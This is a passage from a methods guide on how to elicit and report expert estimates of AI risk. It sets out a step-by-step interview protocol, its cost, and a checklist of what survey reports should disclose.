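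1. An outside survey team runs the panel, and the invitation names the funder. A worried researcher and a sceptic agree on the wording.
2. Six or so researchers talk through the draft questions aloud. When Saeri and colleagues did this, they learned that some AI risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage a year, which was their draft threshold for a financial catastrophe. They raised it to $100 billion, but that left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion in no category, so the questions need checking again after each change.
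3. The team assigns each expert at random to one of about ten interviewers with the same script.
4. On a video call, the interviewer says who will be able to see the answers, defines the terms, and takes the expert through a practice question and the bag of balls. The interviewer presents no arguments about AI.
5. The expert opens a private form and types a best estimate, a lowest and a highest plausible figure, and a deadline if the question leaves one open. The form restates each figure as odds and has a box for "I have no estimate".
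6. The interviewer, who still can't see the form, asks for reasons and for ways the figure could be too high or too low. The expert can then revise it privately, and the team keeps both versions.
7. If the panel includes a debate, other people present the arguments later, and the experts type a new estimate afterwards.

The calls would take about nine person-weeks of work, including training the interviewers. An organiser without the budget for this should email the same form with a short video instead of the call, and spend the savings on testing the questions. Someone surveying several hundred experts could call a random half and send the other half only the form, which would also measure the mode effect.

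### What every report should disclose

Reports on expert judgement often leave out how the researchers obtained it. Soares and colleagues cite a review of 25 company submissions to the British body that decides which treatments the health service should fund. Expert opinion went into 23 of them, but only four appraisals gave details such as the questionnaire or a transcript. A report on AI risk estimates should include:

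- how the experts received the question and gave the answer, and whether anyone could see or hear it at the time
- the exact wording, including any answer options, examples and definitions
- what the experts had read, heard or discussed before giving the number, including other people's estimates
- who paid, who sent the invitation and who asked the questions, with any public position they have taken on AI risk
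- how many interviewers there were, how the organisers assigned them, and how much the answers varied between them
- the promise made about names, and who could link an answer to a person
- the dates of the interviews or survey
- how many people the organisers invited, how many took part, and how many skipped the question or said they had no estimate, separately for each mode
- the full distribution of first estimates, and of revised ones if there were any
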